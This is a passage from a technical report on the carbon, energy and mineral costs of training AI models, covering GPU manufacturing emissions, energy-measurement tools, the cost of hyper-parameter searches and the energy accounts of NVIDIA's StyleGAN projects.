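| 332 g per kWh | 416 kg | 3% | 7% |
| 50 g per kWh | 63 kg | 17% | 34% |

Embodied emissions are about a third of the total for Moshi, which was trained on French electricity. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, lists 22 per cent for BLOOM, an open language model also trained in France, and 11 per cent for Mistral Large 2.

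Manufacturing emissions per GPU-hour rise with the amount of equipment counted and fall with its assumed lifetime. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) covers the H100 section of Jean Zay, a French supercomputer, including its power supply and cooling. Manufacturing this equipment emitted 2,169 tonnes, of which the computing servers account for 748, cooling for 612, storage for 541 and the power chain for 268. The assessment spreads the servers' emissions over ten years. If the 1,456 GPUs ran continuously, the hardware would come to about 0.014 kilograms per GPU-hour, or 0.023 if the servers lasted four years.

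Ten years is a generous assumption for hardware life. Falk and colleagues chose three, citing measurements from working clusters. In the Moshi account, a three-year life raises embodied emissions by 33 per cent, and a six-year life lowers them by 33 per cent. Embodied emissions would double if the hardware were in use 30 per cent of the time instead of 60. These assumptions change the embodied figure more than any plausible change in PUE or GPU power would change the operational one.

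### How much a chip costs to make

Estimates for the H100 differ by a factor of 1.6. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* gives 1,312 kilograms for a board that carries eight of them, or 164 each. ADEME's figure is 270. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, put it at 225, using a simple formula that they could apply to more than 170 NVIDIA cards:

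emissions = 1.97 × chip area + 1.84 × memory + 33.4

The area is in square centimetres, the memory in gigabytes and the result in kilograms. The last term stands for the casing, the heatsink and the circuit board.

Memory explains most of the gap between the formula and NVIDIA's figure. Morand and colleagues attribute 176 kilograms to memory, while NVIDIA attributes 68. The 176 kilograms correspond to 96 gigabytes per card, but the cards on NVIDIA's board have 80. Using 80 gigabytes in the formula gives a total of about 197 kilograms, which roughly halves the gap.

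The rise in manufacturing emissions per card is clearer than their absolute level. Morand and colleagues found that these emissions rose from around 50 kilograms in 2013 to around 200 for recent models, mostly because cards carry more memory. Their formula uses one memory density and one production process for all years, so it probably understates the newest cards and overstates the oldest. In a life-cycle study of its own chips, Google found a 1.8-fold rise between a 2020 TPU and a 2024 one.

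Embodied emissions rise again with NVIDIA's newer B200. NVIDIA reports 2,274 kilograms for a board of eight, or 284 each, with memory responsible for 49 per cent. The board's total is 1.7 times that of the H100 board, but its peak speed is 2.25 times as high, so embodied emissions per operation are about 23 per cent lower, close to the 24 per cent reduction NVIDIA advertises. The saving disappears if developers use the extra speed to run more trials.

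### Minerals, and data that manufacturers have not published

Making chips causes environmental harm beyond carbon emissions. To assess it, Falk and colleagues took apart an A100, the NVIDIA chip that preceded the H100. They dissolved the packaging of some components in hot sulphuric acid to measure the silicon inside, and ground up samples of the parts to identify the elements they contained. They then estimated 16 kinds of environmental damage over the card's life.

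For a card running on French electricity, operation accounted for about 87 per cent of the climate impact. Manufacturing accounted for about 85 per cent of the depletion of minerals and metals and nearly all of the cancer-related toxicity. The chip and its memory caused most of the climate impact of manufacturing, but the copper heatsink caused 80 per cent of the mineral depletion. Using data from the teardown instead of generic databases changed the carbon estimate only modestly but raised the estimate of mineral depletion by a third.

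Life-cycle researchers measure mineral depletion in kilograms of antimony equivalent, which weights each metal by its scarcity relative to antimony. López-Rauhut and colleagues estimate about 8 kilograms for Moshi, 97 per cent of it from manufacturing the hardware. Power supplies contribute the most, followed by memory modules and then GPUs. Keeping servers in use longer reduces this depletion, but moving a project to a cleaner grid barely affects it.

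NVIDIA published the two board summaries in its 2026 fiscal year, so Morrison and colleagues' statement that GPU makers do not disclose the environmental impact of manufacturing is no longer quite true of carbon. The summaries cover only the stages up to the factory gate and give no figures for water or minerals. Falk and colleagues add that NVIDIA discloses too little about its assumptions for outsiders to check the H100 result.

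Where data are still missing, researchers guess or leave hardware out. Morand and colleagues left out the B200 and B300, which replaced the H100 in NVIDIA's sales from late 2024, because they could not find the chips' area. *Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (2026) assumes the same 150-gram casing for every card. The water used to make chips is even harder to estimate. Olmo 3's factor is 0.003 litres per GPU-hour, or about 0.2 per cent of the water in the example, while Mistral puts the embodied share of its water footprint at 5 per cent.

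### What measuring software records

A team can record much of this itself. CodeCarbon, a free program that runs alongside the training code, reads the power of NVIDIA GPUs from their sensors and that of Intel processors from counters on the chip. It estimates the memory's power from its size. *Benchmarking the Energy Savings with Speculative Decoding Strategies* (2026) took a reading every second and added the readings up over time. CodeCarbon multiplies the energy by the carbon intensity of the location, according to *AIMeter* (2025), a paper on a rival tool.

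Software energy readings are reasonably good for the parts they cover. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) compared them with a physical power meter during the training of image classifiers. Over complete training runs, CodeCarbon's results did not differ significantly from the meter's, but NVIDIA's monitoring command reported consistently less energy.

Memory is the weakest part of the estimate, because the software calculates memory power from a rule instead of measuring it. *Calculating Software's Energy Use and Carbon Emissions* (2025), a survey of such tools, mentions a constant of 3 watts per 8 gigabytes. For a server like those used for Moshi, with two terabytes of memory, that rule gives 768 watts, while CodeCarbon's current method gives 126 watts.

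Readings of this kind leave out fans, network cards and the building's cooling. In the Moshi account, the GPUs, processors and memory draw 59 per cent of the server's power, or about 43 per cent of the total once cluster equipment and PUE are included. CodeCarbon can apply a PUE, but the speculative-decoding benchmark set it to 1.0, so the benchmark's figures exclude the building's overhead. Estimating embodied emissions requires a separate tool, such as the open databases and calculators from Boavizta, a French association.

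On shared machines, CodeCarbon attributes the energy of other users' work to the run it is tracking, because it cannot measure individual processor cores, as *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) explains. The error is negligible when GPUs do most of the computation. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) used a CodeCarbon mode that counts only the power attributable to the tracked program, so its figures are lower than the machine's total draw.

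For an H100 cluster, a practical estimate multiplies the measured energy of the GPUs alone by 1.74 and by the data centre's PUE. Applying the 1.74 to a CodeCarbon total would count the processors and memory twice. A team needs to run the tracking software from the first experiment, because if it keeps only GPU-hours, it will have to guess the power afterwards, as López-Rauhut and colleagues did.

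## Why a hyper-parameter search multiplies the cost

The claim that repeated hyper-parameter searches become prohibitive rests on four premises:

1. Developers can find good settings only by trying them out.
2. Each trial costs nearly as much as the final run.
3. Good settings do not carry over to new data, new model sizes or new methods, so every project has to search again.
4. The number of runs multiplied by the cost of one run exceeds most budgets.

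If all four premises are true, the conclusion follows. If one is only partly true, the search costs less. For example, if each trial costs a tenth as much as a full training run, the search costs a tenth of what it would with full runs. The total depends first on the number of trials, and so on whether developers have to find settings by trial and how many attempts they need to get a good result.

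### Counting the runs

The number of runs in a systematic search is a product:

runs = settings × seeds × datasets × methods

The number of runs grows quickly even in a modest experiment. In *Can Adjusting Hyperparameters Lead to Green Deep Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) took five image-recognition models, changed three hyper-parameters in each, tried five values of each hyper-parameter and repeated every run five times, for a total of 375 runs. They changed only one hyper-parameter at a time because they lacked the computing power to change several together. Trying every combination of values would have meant testing 125 combinations per model instead of 15, and 3,125 runs in all.

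A grid search tries every combination of values, so k values for each of d hyper-parameters give k^d settings. The table counts each setting as one training run of StyleGAN3-R at 1024 × 1024 pixels, which takes 0.30 GPU-years and 0.87 megawatt-hours. The last column uses Lambda's current price of $0.79 an hour for a V100.

| Hyper-parameters, five values each | Runs | GPU-years | Megawatt-hours | Rent |
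|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.5 | 4.4 | $10,400 |
| 2 | 25 | 7.5 | 22 | $52,000 |
| 3 | 125 | 37.5 | 109 | $260,000 |
| 4 | 625 | 188 | 544 | $1.3 million |

A server with eight V100s would need nearly five years to run the grid for three hyper-parameters. The 109 megawatt-hours would cause about 36 tonnes of CO2e if the server ran on the Texas electricity that Olmo 3 used. Training each setting with five seeds multiplies every row by five, and running the same search for one competing method doubles the total. Even with one seed and one method, the grid for four hyper-parameters would use more than twice the electricity of the entire StyleGAN3 project.

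The table assumes that every run costs the same, which is only roughly true. Wang and colleagues found that most of the hyper-parameters they changed affected the energy a run used. Lowering the learning rate of one small network, for example, saved about 1.6 kilojoules of GPU energy (less than half a watt-hour) with almost no change in accuracy, but this saving is of little practical use at that scale. Hyper-parameters that set network width or training length matter far more. Doubling the channels in StyleGAN2's high-resolution layers, for instance, halved its training speed. A grid that includes wide networks therefore costs more than the simple product.

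### Random search

Grid search is the most expensive systematic way to look for good settings. In a random search, the developer chooses a range for each hyper-parameter, and a program draws each setting at random from its range. The number of trials does not depend on the number of hyper-parameters.

To see why, call a setting good if it belongs to the best 5 per cent of all the settings in the ranges. One random trial misses that group with probability 0.95, and n independent trials all miss it with probability 0.95^n. For the best share p, the chance of at least one hit is

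1 − (1 − p)^n

With 60 independent random trials, the probability that at least one falls in the best 5 per cent of the search space is 95.4 per cent, and 59 trials are enough for 95 per cent. The calculation is the same whether there are two hyper-parameters or twelve.

| Target | Trials for a 95% chance | GPU-years at StyleGAN3-R's cost | Megawatt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 10% of settings | 29 | 8.7 | 25 |
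| Best 5% | 59 | 18 | 51 |
| Best 1% | 299 | 90 | 260 |

Random search also makes better use of each trial when some hyper-parameters matter much more than others. If only one of three hyper-parameters affects the result, a grid of 125 runs tests five values of that hyper-parameter, 25 times each, while 60 random trials test 60 different values.

Real hyper-parameters do differ this much in importance. For *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) used recorded behaviour to train 162,864 policies, networks that choose actions for a robot or a video-game player. On the 57 continuous-control datasets, mostly simulated robots, three hyper-parameters typically accounted for between 54 and 78 per cent of the measured association between settings and scores. These three often differed between datasets, so a developer could not simply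 have dropped the others from the search. One algorithm had 12 hyper-parameters to tune. A grid of five values each would have needed 244 million runs, so Omi and colleagues used about 200 trials per dataset instead.

The 60-trial rule covers only the best 5 per cent of settings within the chosen ranges, so if the ranges leave out the good values, even the best of those settings may be poor. Omi and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often their best trials and all their trials had a value close to the edge of a range. The median difference was 0.1 percentage points, so their ranges were probably wide enough. If the ranges are very wide, however, most trials go to settings that fail.

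Each further trial is also less likely to improve on the best result so far. In a random search, the nth trial has a one in n chance of beating all the earlier ones. The tenth trial sets a new best one time in ten and the sixtieth one time in sixty, though each uses 0.87 megawatt-hours. A search of 60 trials sets a new best 4.7 times on average, counting the first trial, and another 60 trials add only 0.7.

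### The search for one penalty weight

The StyleGAN series contains an unusually well-documented search for a single hyper-parameter. Its discriminator's loss includes the R1 penalty,

(γ / 2) × E[ |∇D(x)|² ]

where x is a real image, ∇D(x) measures how sharply the discriminator's output changes when the pixels change slightly, and γ is the weight of the penalty. If γ is too low, the discriminator can get too far ahead of the generator. If it is too high, the discriminator becomes too smooth to notice fine detail, and the generator never learns to produce it.

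Karras and colleagues had already seen that the best value of γ depended on the dataset. In 2020, NVIDIA researchers adapting StyleGAN2 to small image collections searched much more thoroughly, trying 16 values from 0.001 to 100 (0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and so on). The best values ranged from 0.01 to 10, a factor of a thousand.

They noticed that the best value grew almost in proportion to the number of pixels, and proposed a starting guess:

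γ₀ = 0.0002 × pixels ÷ batch size

They also recommended trying values between one fifth of this guess and five times this guess. The table compares the guess with the values they settled on. The last row is the original StyleGAN2 setting for photographs of faces.

| Images | Resolution | Batch size | Starting guess | Value used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) | 32 × 32 | 64 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
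| Photographs of faces and cats | 256 × 256 | 64 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Animal faces, medical images | 512 × 512 | 64 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Faces in paintings and sculptures | 1024 × 1024 | 32 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Photographs of faces | 1024 × 1024 | 32 | 6.6 | 10 |

Every value lies within the recommended range, although the one for 256-pixel images is 4.9 times the guess and barely fits. The rule therefore predicts the right order of magnitude but not the best value, which cuts the search from 16 values to about five. The claim that developers can find good settings only by trial is too strong for this hyper-parameter, but the rule itself came from a large search, and developers still need about five runs for every new dataset.

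In 2021 the StyleGAN3 team searched for the best R1 regularization weight, γ, separately for each generator and dataset. For their two new generators, StyleGAN3-T and StyleGAN3-R, they replaced the constant 0.0002 in the formula for γ with each of five values from 0.0002 to 0.005. For their StyleGAN2 baseline, they tried γ = 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. On full-resolution photographs of faces, the best γ was 10 for StyleGAN2 and 32.8 for both new generators. On photographs of beaches, it was 2.0 for StyleGAN2, 4.1 for StyleGAN3-T and 12.3 for StyleGAN3-R. Changing the generator on the same data therefore shifted the best γ by a factor of up to about six.

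The team evidently tried a few values outside its five-value grids. Two of the published values, 3.3 for StyleGAN3-R on painted faces and 12.3 on beaches, correspond to constants of 0.0001 and 0.0015, which are not on the team's list.

Three generators, six sets of images and five hyper-parameter values make 90 combinations. The project's accounts list 63 runs for tuning to individual datasets, mainly this search, and another 18 that produced the published scores, one for each generator on each set of images. The total of 81 runs is less than 90, so the team probably skipped some combinations or reused earlier runs. The 63 tuning runs took 4.54 GPU-years and 13.28 megawatt-hours, while the 18 published runs took 7.75 megawatt-hours. Tuning little more than one hyper-parameter therefore used 1.7 times as much electricity as producing the published scores.

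The 63 tuning runs averaged 0.21 megawatt-hours each, about a quarter of the 0.87 that StyleGAN3-R used at full resolution. Some used smaller images or a generator that needed less energy, and those on painted faces started from an already trained network, which needed 5 million images instead of 25 million. Multiplying 63 runs by 0.87 megawatt-hours would have given 55, four times the true figure. The energy used by the largest run is therefore a poor basis for estimating the energy of a search that covers several datasets.

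The team avoided a grid over several hyper-parameters by reusing earlier values for most of them. They took the batch size, the discriminator's size and its learning rate unchanged from the earlier StyleGAN configurations. They also added a step to the generator that keeps the size of its internal signals steady, which let them use one generator learning rate at every resolution. In their low-resolution ablations they fixed γ at 1 for simplicity. A project with a good predecessor can therefore search one hyper-parameter where a project starting from nothing might have to search five. Reused choices can fail on different data, though. The 2020 team found that three techniques that helped a lot on high-resolution images made results worse on the small CIFAR-10 photographs, which they called somewhat alarming.

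### How much tuning GANs need

Researchers could skip the search and use the settings that a method's inventors recommend. Lucic and colleagues tested this with the Wasserstein GAN, a variant in which the discriminator gives images an unbounded score instead of a probability. With recommended settings, its FID, which measures distance from the real images, was 154.5 on CIFAR-10 and 97.9 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The best of 100 random settings, retrained 50 times, averaged 55.2 and 41.3. Searching therefore cut the FID by more than half on both datasets, a far larger gain than researchers claim for most new methods.

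The study ran the same search for seven kinds of GAN and one older type of generative model, the variational autoencoder, on four datasets. The program drew the learning rate, the strength of any penalty, the number of discriminator updates and a few other settings at random. It tried 100 sets of values for each of the 32 pairs of model and dataset, then repeated each winner 50 times, for a total of 4,800 runs in the main experiment. The whole study used 6.85 GPU-years, so an average run took at most 12.5 hours on a single GPU. This design is feasible only with small networks and simple images. If each run used as much GPU time as training StyleGAN3-R, 4,800 runs would take 1,440 GPU-years.

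In Lucic and colleagues' experiments, no type of GAN was best on every dataset, and a weaker type with a large tuning budget could beat a stronger one with a small budget. Their broader conclusion, that most GANs can reach similar scores with enough tuning, goes further than their results. On CelebA, average FIDs at the best settings ranged from 30.0 for one type to 65.6 for another, a gap many times larger than the variation between repeats. The best type on CelebA, a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, was the worst of the seven on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

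Some methods need fewer trials than others. In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2019) compared ways of keeping the discriminator stable on larger images and more modern networks. For each combination of method and dataset, they tried 24 settings built from values in the literature, then 240 more chosen by Bayesian optimisation. This method uses earlier scores to pick settings that look promising or lie in unexplored parts of the range. They trained models five times with different starting points and reported the median.

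Even so, they called the space of possible GANs "prohibitively large" and did not try to cover it. They first varied the stabilising method with the network and loss fixed, then varied the loss, and then the network. This takes far fewer runs but can miss settings that work well only in combination.

The gradient penalty needed at least six trials to reach an FID below 100. Spectral normalisation, which rescales the discriminator's weights so that no layer can stretch its input too far, got below that after only two. This is partly because the gradient penalty has a strength to tune, and every additional hyper-parameter makes a good combination harder to find. A laboratory can therefore sometimes save more by choosing a method that needs less tuning than by improving its search. Combining several stabilising methods improved the scores further, but Kurach and colleagues judged the gain marginal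 for the effort.

Lucic and colleagues found that Bayesian optimisation and random search gave comparable results, although Bayesian optimisation should in theory do better because it uses the results of earlier trials. Using those results also means the trials can't all run at once. Kurach and colleagues ran their Bayesian optimisation in 12 rounds of ten trials, and each round could start only after the previous one had finished. A random search can run all its trials at the same time if there are enough chips.

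### Settings and seeds

A search finds the setting with the best observed score, but part of that score is luck. Suppose a developer tries 100 equally good settings, and FID varies between seeds as much as it did in the eight repeated BigGAN runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.62. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of the 100 will, by chance alone, score on average about 1.6 points better than its true mean. That is over four times the 0.36 points by which the modified BigGAN improved on the original.

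Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly (2018), in *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation*, found that the best results of a hyper-parameter search for text-generating GANs usually came from a lucky seed. They therefore ran 100 random trials for each model, retrained the best setting seven times, and reported the mean and spread of those seven runs.

Retraining only the best setting adds little compute to the search. A search of 60 trials followed by five repeats of the best setting takes 65 runs, while training every setting five times would take 300. Searching with a single seed may miss a good setting because of an unlucky seed, but it usually finds another that is about as good.

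Failed runs are hard to interpret when training can also fail by chance. The first versions of StyleGAN3-R sometimes collapsed at random early in training because the discriminator focused too heavily on fine detail. The team fixed this by blurring all the images the discriminator saw at the start, then gradually removing the blur over the first 200,000 images. Until developers find such a fix, they cannot tell from one crashed trial whether the hyper-parameters or the random seed caused the failure.

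Fixing the random seed does not make two training runs identical. Kurach and colleagues point out that some GPU operations are nondeterministic, and that turning off the optimisations responsible often makes training about ten times slower.

Omi and colleagues compared settings with seeds on a much larger scale, using nearly one million GPU-hours (about 114 GPU-years) at roughly six GPU-hours per run. For each of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, they compared the variation in scores between settings with the variation between seeds. Settings caused more variation in 92 per cent of the combinations, and in 83 per cent after they removed outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, the two sources of variation were about equal.

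Developers with few runs available should therefore use most of them to try new settings at first. Repeating one untuned setting five times only gives a precise estimate of a poor result. Once the search has found several good candidates, the random seed affects results as much as the remaining differences between settings do, so repeats become worthwhile.

Omi and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit of their full search, about 200 trials, a shorter one would have delivered. On the continuous-control tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials, and they recommend that range as a practical compromise. This fits the probability calculation well, since 25 random trials have a 72 per cent chance of finding at least one of the best 5 per cent of settings, and 50 have a 92 per cent chance.

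On Atari video games, the best score kept rising throughout the search.

These were mostly not generative models of images or text, and a run took about as much compute as a few hours on one GPU, so the figure of 25 to 50 trials may not hold for a large image generator. The figure's main strength is that it comes from observed searches rather than a formula. If each trial took as much compute and energy as training StyleGAN3-R, 25 to 50 trials would use 7.5 to 15 GPU-years and 22 to 44 megawatt-hours. That is far less than a grid search over three hyper-parameters would use, but still 25 to 50 times as much as training the model once.

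In the same study, policies performed much worse without a search. Omi and colleagues scored each policy so that zero meant random behaviour and one meant the behaviour in the recorded data. Excluding the top and bottom quarters of scores, the default settings of a widely used software library averaged 0.47 across 25 test environments, while fully tuned settings averaged 0.93. Defaults built from good settings on other datasets closed about half the gap, so a search could still improve on them.

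### How unequal budgets distort comparisons

Researchers usually introduce a new method by showing that it beats older ones. If they tune their own method carefully and run the older ones with default settings, the comparison measures the tuning as well as the method.

If the scores of random settings follow the same bell curve for two equally good methods, the best of five trials will on average be 1.2 standard deviations better than the mean, and the best of 100 trials will be 2.5 standard deviations better. The method with 100 trials will therefore appear to win by about 1.3 standard deviations, only because its search was larger.

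Tuning also changed how real methods ranked. When Omi and colleagues compared algorithms using the original code and the inventors' recommended settings, BCQ ranked above IQL. After full tuning on the same 49 datasets, IQL was ahead. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, copies the recorded actions and often sits near the bottom of published rankings. With proper tuning it rose to about the middle on continuous-control tasks, and a version trained only on the better recordings came first on Atari games.

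On continuous-control tasks, a search of 25 to 50 trials was enough to find good settings for each algorithm but not always enough to show which algorithm was best. Comparing methods therefore requires a larger search for each method than developing a single model does.

Semeniuta and colleagues found a similar effect in text generation. Earlier papers on text GANs had reported the score of the single best run. When Semeniuta and colleagues gave every model 100 trials, none of the GANs was convincingly better than an ordinary language model. The searches also consistently favoured settings with less adversarial training, which suggests that adversarial training was making the models worse.

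A fair comparison requires tuning each method separately, not just giving each the same number of trials. The 2020 team at NVIDIA ran an extensive grid search for each rival technique they compared with their own. One of them, the Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, was so unstable in their setup that they had to lower its learning rate from 0.0025 to 0.0010 and switch off 16-bit arithmetic, which made its runs slower. If they had reused their own settings, that technique would have looked worse than it was. Fair comparison is therefore one reason searches grow so large, because the number of methods multiplies the number of runs, as do the numbers of settings, seeds and datasets.

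### Reporting the score against the budget

A fairer report shows the best score each method reaches after one, two, five or more trials, so readers can compare methods at the number of trials they can run.

The curve requires no further training. Lucic and colleagues drew smaller random samples from the results of their 100 trials and recorded the best FID in each. They did this 5,000 times for each budget to get the average best score and its spread. Kurach and colleagues instead simulated a developer who first tries settings from the literature and then searches for new ones, and averaged over 1,000 simulations.

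For a random search, a formula gives the average directly. Sort the N results from best to worst and call them s₁ to s_N. The expected best result of k trials is

Σ s_i × [ ((N − i + 1) / N)^k − (i-th remainder) ], where the i-th remainder is ((N − i) / N)^k

The bracket is the probability that the best of k random draws is the result in position i. Suppose five trials gave FIDs of 5, 6, 8, 12 and 30. The expected best score is then 12.2 for one draw, 7.7 for two, 6.3 for three and 5.5 for five. Most of the gain comes from the second draw, because two draws are unlikely to both come from the two worst settings.

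Two such curves can cross, because a method with few hyper-parameters, or with one that hardly matters, tends to do well after a handful of trials, while a more complicated method may overtake it after 50. Kurach and colleagues likewise recommend the usual GAN loss with spectral normalisation when computing is limited, and suggest adding the gradient penalty when more is available.

These curves hold only for the ranges and the dataset of the original search, and the formula cannot predict what more than N trials would find, because it uses only existing results. The curves also depend on developers recording every trial. If a team leaves out failed runs, the method looks easier to tune than it is, and the next laboratory will budget for too few runs.

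## Energy accounts of whole GAN projects

Between 2019 and 2021, NVIDIA researchers published the electricity use of three image-generator projects, including failed runs and results left out of the papers. These generators are outdated now that diffusion is the leading method, but the accounts show in unusual detail how a project uses its computing.

Karras and colleagues published the first energy account with StyleGAN2. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2020) included the second, for StyleGAN2-ADA, a version for small image collections. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) included one for StyleGAN3.

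| | StyleGAN2 (2019) | StyleGAN2-ADA (2020) | StyleGAN3 (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | not stated | 3,387 | 1,876 |
| GPU-years (V100) | 51.05 | 143.76 | 91.77 |
| Electricity, whole project | 131.61 MWh | 325.06 MWh | 224.62 MWh |
| Electricity, one run at 1024 × 1024 | 0.68 MWh | about 0.7 MWh | 0.87 MWh |
| Total divided by one such run | 194 | about 460 | 258 |

The StyleGAN2-ADA totals come from the project's itemised list and differ by at most 8 per cent from the figures elsewhere in the paper. The text gives the electricity as about 300 megawatt-hours in one place and 325 in another, and the GPU time as 135 years. Without the code release, the list adds up to 298 megawatt-hours and 131 GPU-years, so the lower figures may come from a draft written before the release work was finished.

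### How the researchers measured power

For each StyleGAN2 job, the researchers logged how long it ran, how many GPUs it used and which of their two clusters it ran on. They then measured the power draw of a DGX-1, NVIDIA's server with eight V100s, while it trained the final network. They measured each cluster separately because the two had different versions of the server. If a job used fewer than eight GPUs, they scaled the power down in proportion. The procedure follows the guidelines of the Green500, a ranking of supercomputers by energy efficiency, and the two later projects used the same guidelines.

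Dividing the StyleGAN2 project's electricity by its GPU time gives an average of 294 watts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the rest of the server. The averages for individual items on the list range from about 260 to 340 watts, presumably because the project used two kinds of server.

Applying the power measured for the final network to every job is more reliable than using the rated power of the chips. However, jobs that stalled or trained small networks probably drew less power, so the totals may be somewhat high. The measurement also leaves out energy used outside the server, such as for cooling. In a data centre with a PUE of 1.2, the 132 megawatt-hours for StyleGAN2 would become 158.

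The accounts report electricity use but not emissions. The three projects used 681 megawatt-hours in total. That would cause about 226 tonnes of CO2e with the Texas electricity that Olmo 3 used, or 34 tonnes on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour.

### What the electricity paid for

The next table groups the items by purpose and gives their energy use in megawatt-hours, with each item's share of the project in brackets. The groupings are approximate because the three lists use different categories.

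| Purpose | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN2-ADA | StyleGAN3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early exploration | 58.9 (45%) | 52.1 (16%) | 42.5 (19%) |
| Exploration within the project | 31.5 (24%) | 87.4 (27%) | 118.1 (53%) |
| Setting up baselines and ablations, tuning | no separate item | 30.7 (9%) | 45.8 (20%) |
| Published results and figures | 18.3 (14%) | 108.0 (33%) | 14.4 (6%) |
| Results left out of the paper | 12.1 (9%) | 11.8 (4%) | 3.9 (2%) |
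| Runs lost to technical problems | no separate item | 8.4 (3%) | no separate item |
| Code release | 10.8 (8%) | 26.7 (8%) | no separate item |

Exploration took 69 per cent of the electricity for StyleGAN2, 43 per cent for StyleGAN2-ADA and 71 per cent for StyleGAN3. Much of this was design work. The StyleGAN2 project began with a fault in the original StyleGAN, which put blobs resembling water droplets into most of its images. The researchers had to find the cause, redesign part of the generator and compare nine combinations of generator and discriminator on two sets of images. In StyleGAN3 they tackled a different fault, in which details such as hair and fur stuck to fixed pixel positions when a generated face moved. They rebuilt the generator in steps, and the 1,207 runs of project exploration led to the two final designs.

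StyleGAN2-ADA used a third of its electricity on published figures, far more than the other two projects, because many of its graphs needed a complete training run for every point. One comparison of methods across different amounts of training data took 174 runs, with three for each case. Another 144 runs tested whether a smaller discriminator would help when images are scarce, but it generally made the results worse. These 144 runs used 15.9 megawatt-hours, about 23 times as much as training the final StyleGAN2 network.

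Running rival methods also added to the project's energy use. The comparison that included BigGAN used 7.1 megawatt-hours, and about half of the project's BigGAN runs failed to converge.

Bugs and infrastructure faults spoiled 255 of the StyleGAN2-ADA runs, or 7.5 per cent, but these runs used only 2.6 per cent of the project's electricity, probably because most of them stopped early. These totals exclude runs that collapsed because of poor settings, which are counted under exploration or the paper's figures. Testing the code for release took 375 runs and over three times as much electricity as the spoiled runs.

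The share used for hyper-parameter search is harder to determine. In the StyleGAN3 account, the 63 runs that tuned mainly the R1 weight took 5.9 per cent. Setting up the ablations, which included tuning the intermediate designs, took another 14.5 per cent. In the StyleGAN2-ADA account, the 9 per cent for baselines includes all of their tuning.

The exploration items must also include some tuning, but it is not listed separately. For StyleGAN2, Karras and colleagues attribute most of the electricity to shaping ideas, testing hypotheses and tuning hyper-parameters, without giving a figure for each. They report using no automated tuning tools. A project total of 132 or 325 megawatt-hours is therefore the energy used to invent a method, and it greatly overstates the energy needed to tune an existing one.

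### What the total-to-final ratio measures

The ratio of total to final electricity is the number of runs multiplied by the average energy per run, divided by the energy of the final run. StyleGAN3 took 1,876 runs that averaged 0.12 megawatt-hours, about a seventh of the 0.87 megawatt-hours needed for StyleGAN3-R at full resolution. The ratio is therefore about a seventh of 1,876, close to the 258 in the first table.

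The average StyleGAN2-ADA run also used about a seventh of the energy of a full-resolution run. Its developers did most of their sweeps on 256 × 256 images with a lighter network that trained 4.6 times as fast as the original. If all 3,387 runs had been at full size, the project would have used about 2,400 megawatt-hours instead of 325. In both projects, the average trial used much less energy than the final run, and the developers could not have done thousands of runs otherwise.

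The ratio also depends a lot on what counts as final. The usual figures of 194 and 258 divide the electricity used by the whole project by the electricity used to train one network on photographs of faces. But the StyleGAN3 project published scores for 18 networks, along with its ablations. Dividing by the electricity for all published results gives a ratio of 7 for StyleGAN2, 3 for StyleGAN2-ADA and 16 for StyleGAN3. StyleGAN2-ADA has the highest ratio on the first measure and the lowest on the second. It had no single final model, since its purpose was to develop a training technique that would work on many small datasets.

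A more efficient final run raises the ratio of a project's total electricity use to that of its final run, even though the total doesn't increase. By 2021, NVIDIA's researchers could train a slightly modified StyleGAN2 on the same faces in 1,106 GPU-hours, compared with 1,728 for the original on the same type of chip. At the original's power draw, a final run of that length would have put the StyleGAN2 project's ratio above 300.

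The ratio also doesn't account for reuse. Someone who trains StyleGAN2 on new images without tuning needs only one run, which uses 0.68 megawatt-hours. Someone who needs five runs to find a good R1 weight uses 3.4 megawatt-hours in total. Once 39 people have each done five runs, their combined electricity use matches what NVIDIA used for development, and the development electricity per user keeps falling as more people train the model.

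The StyleGAN2-ADA project used computing to remove a hyper-parameter that later users would otherwise have had to search for. With few training images, the discriminator memorises them and stops giving the generator useful feedback. Distorting the images before the discriminator sees them, for example by rotating them or changing their colours, can prevent this. Each distortion is applied with probability p, and the best p depends on the size of the dataset. Strong distortion gave the best results with 2,000 training images, but every kind of distortion made results worse with 140,000. A fixed p would therefore require a compute-intensive grid search for each new dataset.

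ADA stands for adaptive discriminator augmentation, which adjusts p during training. Every four batches, the software checks what share of the real images the discriminator scores as real, raises p if the discriminator appears to be memorising, and lowers it otherwise. Adjusting p this way beat the best fixed value found by grid search, and it adds almost nothing to the energy a run uses.

The method saves four runs, or 2.8 megawatt-hours, for a user who would otherwise have tried five values of p at full resolution. About 116 such users would save as much energy as the whole project consumed. The StyleGAN3 team benefited early, using the method with its default settings on four of its six main image datasets.

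A laboratory uses more electricity per successful method than even these accounts show, though how much more is unknown. Each account begins with the early runs that influenced the decision to start the project, but omits experiments that led nowhere and so never became part of a published project.

### ClimateGAN, a small academic project

Schmidt, Luccioni and colleagues (2021) built ClimateGAN, which adds realistic floods to street photographs to make the effects of climate change more vivid. They counted all the GPU hours they used, from the first experiments to the last tuning runs, and weighted them by how busy the GPUs were. With an online calculator, they converted the total into 363 kilograms of CO2e, which they compare to driving an average car for 900 miles.

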